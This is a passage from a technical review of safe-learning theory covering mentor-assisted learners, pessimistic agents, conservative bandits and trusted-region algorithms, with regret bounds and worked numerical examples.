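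The basic assumption, *local generalization*, is that if the mentor would take some action in a similar situation, the action is nearly as safe here:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are situations, each described by $n$ numbers, and $L$ is a constant. For instance, a treatment that is right for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

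This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's regret tends to 1 in the worst case, which means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The only alternative is for the learner to keep asking questions at a constant rate.

In one example of their construction, a million situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, which shrinks to zero at the section's edges. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern. A learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and there it can only guess. It takes the risky action on about 450,000 steps, at an average risk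 of one in 40,000 per step, so its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

The mentor's behaviour must also follow some pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn in ordinary online prediction, where no mistake is catastrophic. One measure of such a class is its *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible predictor. If this number is finite, the class is learnable whatever situations arise.

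Many simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of mentors who brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. An adversary can force mistakes forever by choosing distances between the largest known "brake" and the smallest known "don't brake". But the *VC dimension* of this class, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions, is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that the adversary can choose only their probabilities and can't concentrate them in a tiny region.

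Under either assumption, the following algorithm works:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following and proposes an action on the basis of these weights.
2. If the mentor has taken the proposed action in a recorded situation within distance $\rho$ of the present one, the learner takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and records the answer.
3. It also asks at random with a small probability, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.

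The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity check limits the extra risk from each mistake to about $L\rho$. Together they drive both the total regret and the rate of asking the mentor to zero as the horizon grows. A class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless is therefore also learnable when they are catastrophic, provided that there is a mentor and similar situations call for similar actions.

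### From survival to reward

A car that never moves is safe but useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, show that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. This holds even in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Later versions of the work build the result from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

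1. *From constant feedback to occasional feedback.* Take a predictor that makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes when it sees the right answer on all of $k$ steps. If it instead asks on a random $k$ of $T$ steps, it makes at most about $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ mistakes overall, since each mistake on a queried step stands for about $T/k$ mistakes in the whole run.
2. *From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.* Adding the familiarity check means that each mistake adds at most $L\rho$ to the risk.
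3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* This requires no change to the algorithm. If its total extra risk is at most $R$, its regret in the MDP is at most $(T+1)R$, which is sublinear if $R$ goes to zero.

The third reduction relies on splitting regret into two parts. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the learner's state and action, and let $s^m_t$ be the state that the mentor would have reached if it had acted alone from the start. Adding and subtracting the reward for the mentor's action in the learner's state gives

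$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based regret}} .$$

State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in. Action-based regret is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would choose in the learner's own states. If the learner goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, nearly all the regret is state-based, because no action in Hell is better than any other. Standards that evaluate a learner only from its current state omit state-based regret.

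Action-based regret is small because the learner rarely departs from the mentor's policy, and does so only in familiar situations. State-based regret is harder to limit, since one wrong action can affect every later state. Plaut and colleagues assume that borrowing the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. They choose a payoff function $\mu$ that measures these changes and apply the guarantee against catastrophe to it. They can choose $\mu$ afterwards because the learner never sees payoffs, so the same behavior satisfies the guarantee for every suitable $\mu$. The chance that the learner has ended up in a worse state than the mentor is therefore at most about $R$ on any step, which adds up to at most $TR$ over the run.

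The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows what this means for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Distance at which the learner asks | Mistakes | Extra risk of catastrophe | Questions, and also regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
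| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks for help on more than half of all steps, and the bound still allows it to lose more than half the reward. Both figures are high because a high-dimensional space has so many distinct regions. Covering a line of length 1 in steps of 0.001 takes about 1,000 questions, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about 285,000 even at a spacing of 0.28. Reducing the extra risk to 0.03 in ten dimensions would take about $10^{33}$ steps. Even the first row is optimistic, because the bound multiplies both the extra risk and the regret by a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million steps.

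Plaut and colleagues accept that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. Their learner also ignores the rewards it receives and learns only from the mentor, which wastes information.

### How good the mentor has to be

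In these results, regret compares the learner with the mentor, who may perform badly. If the mentor leaves the car parked, a learner that does the same has zero regret. Since Plaut and colleagues' learner doesn't use rewards, it cannot discover that driving would be better. Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor, but only because its list of hypotheses includes the true one.

Low regret relative to the mentor also doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps, and a learner with 0.03 regret might then have a 34% chance. In their work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Their bound is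 still useful when the mentor is imperfect, because it shows how quickly the learner's risk can rise above the mentor's.

This reply is reasonable where people already do the work well. Plaut and colleagues have in mind a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon, or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The reply is weaker for tasks that no person can do safely, which are among those people might most want a machine to do.

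A safe mentor also has to be available. Liaw and Plaut note that this can be costly or impractical at scale, so they study learning without a mentor. The number of questions can keep growing even if the rate of asking is guaranteed to go to zero. If a thousand machines each ask 32,000 questions in a million steps, the mentor has to answer 32 million.

It also matters whether the mentor chooses actions or only watches and intervenes, because someone who acts safely may still supervise poorly. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a mentor may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it. For example, a driver who would never disable the brakes might not notice a software change that disables them.

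The assumption that similar situations need similar treatment may also fail. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.99 and 3.01 mm look almost the same but need different treatment. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the situation would place these two cases far apart. The learner doesn't have to know this description or the constant $L$, but it must measure how far a new situation is from the recorded ones. This amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they acknowledge is a major open problem. Some assumption about similarity is necessary, though. If every departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is impossible even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are smooth.

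### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, in which the future may depend on the entire past. It uses no measure of similarity. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, it collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

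Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to a model in which a new drug is harmless and 3% to a model in which it is lethal. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent considers only the first model and may use the drug. With $\beta=0.99$, it must also consider the second, so it judges the drug by the lethal outcome.

An agent like this might never try anything new, so it has a mentor. To decide whether to let the mentor act, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

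Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero, and that in the long run its expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's. In one example where it is higher, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

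The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and suppose that a program with limited time and memory could detect it. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, rather than the mentor, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ compares $w(\mu)$ with the prior probability of a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

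Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same observations, so no evidence can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing $E$ is then zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide. The dogmatic prior that can trap AIXI in a foolish policy works in the same way, but here the agent stays safe because it never stops suspecting that something new leads to Hell.

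Nobody has to describe the disaster to the agent or even be able to recognize it, which is a great advantage over methods that need a list of forbidden outcomes. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the agent would then start by assigning a much higher probability to the true model.

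The agent is just as wary of good events that have never happened before. If no one has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave curing it to the mentor. Once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it again.

The guarantee about reward is also weaker than a regret bound. It holds only in the limit, without a bound on the rate of convergence, and it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. The agent is idealized too, because its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of world-models.

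*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of guarantee. Its agent has a universal prior, like AIXI's, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward look risky. The paper proves that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor is sublinear. It also proves that the agent's own reward-seeking policy does not trigger any given event with a simple description until a mentor has. Finding a computable approximation remains future work, as does preventing the agent from creating unsafe successors.

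## The view that the learner should fall back on a safe default

A learner without a mentor may still know one action that does no serious harm. For example, a factory can keep its present settings, and a robot can often stand still. On this view, the learner should treat that action as its default and try an alternative only when it has good evidence for it or could absorb the loss from a mistake. This takes much less outside knowledge than a mentor provides, because someone only has to name one acceptable action in advance and doesn't have to answer questions during the run.

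### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm might lose more than that early on. Wu and colleagues therefore require that at every step $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t .$$

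Here $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the default, $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the action taken at step $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share the company is willing to lose.

Suppose the default gives a reward of 0.5 per step and $\alpha$ is 10%. The learner must average at least 0.45 per step, so each step on the default adds 0.05 to its surplus over this minimum. If rewards can't fall below 0, trying an unknown action reduces the surplus by at most 0.45, so the learner can try one after nine default steps. If the action could reduce the surplus by 1, the learner must first take 20 default steps. A possible reduction of a million requires 20 million steps, during which the default yields a total reward of 10 million. If the learner doesn't know how low rewards can go, no surplus is certain to be enough. The method therefore needs a known reward range, and the wait grows in proportion to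 the possible loss.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the action that UCB would take. It then computes a pessimistic estimate of what its savings would be after that action, and takes the default instead if the estimate is negative. For an action it has hardly tried, the pessimistic estimate of the reward is 0, the bottom of the range.

A cruder method would stay on the default until its savings covered the entire regret bound of an ordinary algorithm, and then switch to that algorithm. If the bound is 300 units, this takes 6,000 steps. If the best action pays 0.6, those steps alone lose 600 units. Conservative UCB alternates between saving and experimenting, and its worst-case regret is of order

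$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of alternatives to the default. The constraint only adds a term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt T$. In simulations with a 10% allowance, the algorithm's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

No algorithm can avoid some term of this kind. For four alternatives, 10,000 steps and a default with a reward of 0.5, Wu and colleagues' lower bound on regret is about 28 units with a 10% allowance and 155 with a 0.1% allowance. The bound applies even if the learner must meet the constraint only at the end of the run. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the extra term in their guarantee is instead of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the square.

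The constraint applies to average rewards, so it allows rare disasters, as a limit on expected cost does. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards the learner receives.

Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, require every step to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the default's, so high reward on some steps can't make up for low reward on another. Their learner begins by making small random changes to the default action. These changes can meet the requirement because each action is a list of numbers and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so a small enough change alters the expected reward only a little.

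### A fixed limit on the loss against the default

A 10% allowance grows with time. Over 10,000 steps, it lets the learner fall 500 units behind the default, more than the 309 units in Exp3's bound. One might prefer to cap the total loss relative to the default at a fixed number $B$.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows that this can make the learner forgo a lot of reward. Suppose the only alternative has an average reward that differs from the default's by $\Delta$. Detecting the difference takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries, and if the alternative is worse, those tries lose about $1/\Delta$ in total. The learner therefore can't investigate differences much smaller than $1/B$ without risking a loss of more than $B$. If the alternative is actually better by about $1/B$, the learner may never find out, and forgoes about $T/B$ units.

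Over 10,000 steps and ignoring constants, limiting regret against the default to 100 units allows a regret of 100 against the alternative. Lowering the limit to 10 raises that regret to 1,000, and lowering it to 1 raises it to 10,000. Lattimore proves that no bandit algorithm can avoid this trade-off, so if the limit stays constant as $T$ grows, the worst-case regret against some other action grows linearly.

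The trade-off disappears if the learner can see what every action would have earned, as an investor can from published share prices, because it can then study an alternative without taking it. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, use this kind of feedback in COMPASS-Hedge. The algorithm divides its weight between the default and Hedge, a standard algorithm that favours actions with low past losses.

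Suppose COMPASS-Hedge currently budgets for Hedge to fall up to 128 units behind the best single action. It proceeds as follows:

1. It gives Hedge about 1/128 of the weight. Even if Hedge uses up the whole budget, the combination loses only about 1 unit relative to the default.
2. If the default falls more than 256 units behind the best action, Hedge must be about 128 units ahead of the default. The combination has then gained about 1 unit on the default.
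3. It doubles Hedge's share. The next phase risks about 2 units, of which the first gain covers 1. If that phase also ends in a gain, the total gain is about 3 units, and the following phase risks 4.

At every stage, the possible loss exceeds the accumulated gains by only about 1 unit, apart from small errors that add up over the phases. If Hedge exceeds its budget, the algorithm at least doubles the budget and restarts with a small share for Hedge, which happens at most about $\log_2 T$ times.

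The resulting regret against the default is of order $(\ln T)^2$. The regret against the best action is of order $\sqrt{T\ln A}\,(\ln T)^2$ for $A$ actions, as long as the environment doesn't react too strongly to the learner. If losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one action is best by a gap $\Delta$, the regret is of order $\ln A\,(\ln T)^2/\Delta$. The same algorithm works in both cases, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which one applies.

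These guarantees are mainly useful for long runs. For 10,000 steps, $(\ln T)^2$ is about 85, only slightly less than $\sqrt T = 100$. For a trillion steps, $(\ln T)^2$ is about 760, while $\sqrt T$ is one million. Hu and colleagues don't know whether the logarithmic factors are necessary.

They also tested the algorithm on ten years of daily share prices, with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index as the default. COMPASS-Hedge fell about 0.15 units behind the fund, while ordinary Hedge fell more than 1 unit behind. One unit equals 20 percentage points of summed daily returns. The result is good evidence that COMPASS-Hedge is safe but weaker evidence that it learns, because both it and the fund ended about 20 units behind Nvidia, the best stock in hindsight.

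COMPASS-Hedge requires losses in $[0,1]$. To fit share prices into that range, Hu and colleagues clipped daily returns at plus and minus 10%, so a stock that fell 40% in a day was counted as falling 10%. If the losses had a range of one million instead of one, a regret of 85 units against the default would become 85 million.

### Losses without a lower limit

Doing nothing often earns zero reward. With such a default, a conservative bandit that may lose up to 10% of the default's reward can't build up an allowance for trying actions that might lose reward. Liaw and Plaut study this case without assuming a lower limit on rewards.

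At each step, their learner sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. It can *abstain*, which always gives a reward of 0 and teaches it nothing, or *commit*, which means following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing gives an average reward $r(x)$ that is at most 1 but can be far below zero, and the learner observes this reward with random noise. The inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution.

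The origin, $x=0$, represents a completely familiar situation, and committing there has a positive reward. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The main assumption, much like local generalization in the previous section, is that the reward changes at a limited rate:

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

This is the setting in which, as mentioned earlier, a single incautious step can have infinite expected regret. The proof is short. Let $r(x)=1-L\lVert x\rVert$, and suppose that the learner always commits on the first step. Abstaining would have given 0, and regret on later steps can't be negative, so

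$$\mathbb E[R_T]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[0-r(x_1)]\;=\;L\,\mathbb E\lVert x_1\rVert-1 .$$

If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. An example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. With its standard scale, inputs at distances between 10 and 100 add about 1.5 to the average distance, and so does every further tenfold range, so the average is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first commitment doesn't help, because the next input comes from the same distribution.

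Caution can't solve every case either. Suppose that every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, and that committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good environment but gives $1-LT$ at that distance in a bad one. Until the learner commits, it sees only zeros in both environments, so its probability $q$ of ever committing is the same in each. Its regret is at least $(1-q)T$ in the good environment and at least $q(LT-1)$ in the bad one. With $L=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, at least one of these is about 5,000 or more, whatever $q$ is. This is Heaven or Hell again, except that the learner has a safe default, which forgoes all the reward if committing is good.

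### Learning inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only at distances where a mistake is affordable:

1. It draws a *trusted region* of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If an input lies outside the region, the learner abstains.
3. If an input lies inside, the learner looks up the average reward from its earlier commitments in the same cube. It adds a margin for noise and another for differences within the cube.
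4. If the total is negative, it abstains in that cube from then on. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

For $n=1$ and 10,000 steps, the region extends 9.2 units in each direction and contains about 400 cubes, which here are intervals of length 0.046. The learner is optimistic inside the region, where it commits until the evidence is bad, and pessimistic outside it.

The smoothness assumption limits the losses this optimism can cause. Committing at the origin has a positive reward, so an input in the trusted region can't have an average reward much below $-L\ln T$. With $L=1$, the average loss from a commitment is therefore at most about 9.3 units, although losses over the whole space are unbounded. Apart from noise, this limits the loss on every step, which an ordinary regret bound doesn't do.

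The total regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}\;+\;T\cdot\mathbb P\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\big),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers reward forgone outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the chance of falling outside tends to zero as $T$ grows, so regret is sublinear.

A learner that always abstains has regret at most $T$, so the bound is useful only when it is below $T$. The table shows when the first term exceeds $T$, ignoring constants and taking $L+\sigma^2=1$.

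| Dimensions of the input | First term | Steps until it falls below $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$ | 24 million |
| 2 | $T^{3/4}(\ln T)^3$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 10 | $T^{11/12}(\ln T)^{11}$ | $10^{390}$ |

The algorithm can do much better than its bound. Liaw and Plaut simulated it on one-dimensional inputs drawn from either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. They ran each setting ten times, with horizons of up to 500,000 steps. The reward for committing was either always 1 or $1-|x|$, with noise of variance 1. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard version of UCB for smooth rewards.

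With Gaussian inputs, UCB did well even when the reward was $1-|x|$. The most extreme of 500,000 such inputs is typically only about 11 units from the origin, so reckless exploration loses little reward. With Cauchy inputs, UCB did extremely badly. The most extreme input is typically more than 400,000 units away, and committing there once can lose almost as much as the entire run could possibly earn. Always abstaining avoids such losses but forgoes about 0.28 units of reward per step, or 140,000 over the longest run. The cautious algorithm learned to commit near the origin and had low regret.

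### When there is no harmless action

For a patient with a severe infection, doing nothing can be fatal. If the reward for abstaining is set to 0 and committing is measured relative to it, committing might be worth a million units, because it could save the patient's life. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is never worth more than 1. Without that assumption, a single abstention could also be a disaster.

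Conservative bandits and COMPASS-Hedge guarantee only that the learner won't do much worse than the default, so the default doesn't have to be harmless. This guarantee is useful in medicine or manufacturing, where the usual practice is already acceptable. It offers little protection if the usual practice is dangerous, or if the task is new and has no usual practice.

### Reward that caution gives up

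In the simulation with Cauchy inputs and 500,000 steps, about 4.8% of inputs fall outside the trusted region. If committing always gives a reward of 1, the learner loses about 24,000 units of reward by abstaining on these inputs, and it never finds out that it could have committed safely. The share of such inputs shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln T$, so halving it requires squaring the horizon to 250 billion steps.

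Any safe learner must accept some of this loss, like the linear regret in Saligrama's example of the worn machine, but a better algorithm could avoid part of it. If inputs near the edge of the region have an average reward of 1, smoothness guarantees that committing does no harm up to a distance of $1/L$ beyond them. The learner could therefore extend the region step by step, much as in Kosoy's expanding safety envelope. Liaw and Plaut suggest this improvement, but their current algorithm keeps the region fixed and doesn't use what it learns in one cube to judge the next.

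### Smoothness in place of a range

A sceptic could say that Liaw and Plaut still assume a bounded reward range, only now inside the trusted region. Rewards there lie between about $-L\ln T$ and 1, and $L$ multiplies the regret bound much as the width $W$ did before. If $L$ is one million, a commitment at the edge of the region can lose about 9.2 million units in a run of 10,000 steps, in which the learner can earn at most 10,000. The theorem still holds because a long enough horizon makes up for any given loss, but a learner whose run ends sooner doesn't recover it.

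Assuming smoothness still has an advantage over assuming a bounded range, which has to hold everywhere, including in situations the learner will never understand. Under smoothness, losses can grow without limit far from the origin, and the learner can reduce its exposure by choosing a smaller region. With $L$ equal to one million, a radius of 0.001 would keep the average loss from a commitment to about 1,000 units, but the learner would abstain almost everywhere.

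This protection depends on losses growing gradually. If they jump at a sharp boundary, as in the earlier example of the 3 mm spot, $L$ has to be very large. The algorithm also needs the value of $L$ in advance, and Liaw and Plaut leave the case of an unknown $L$ to future work. A learner can't safely estimate $L$ by experiment, because it would discover a sudden drop in reward only by committing on the wrong side of it.
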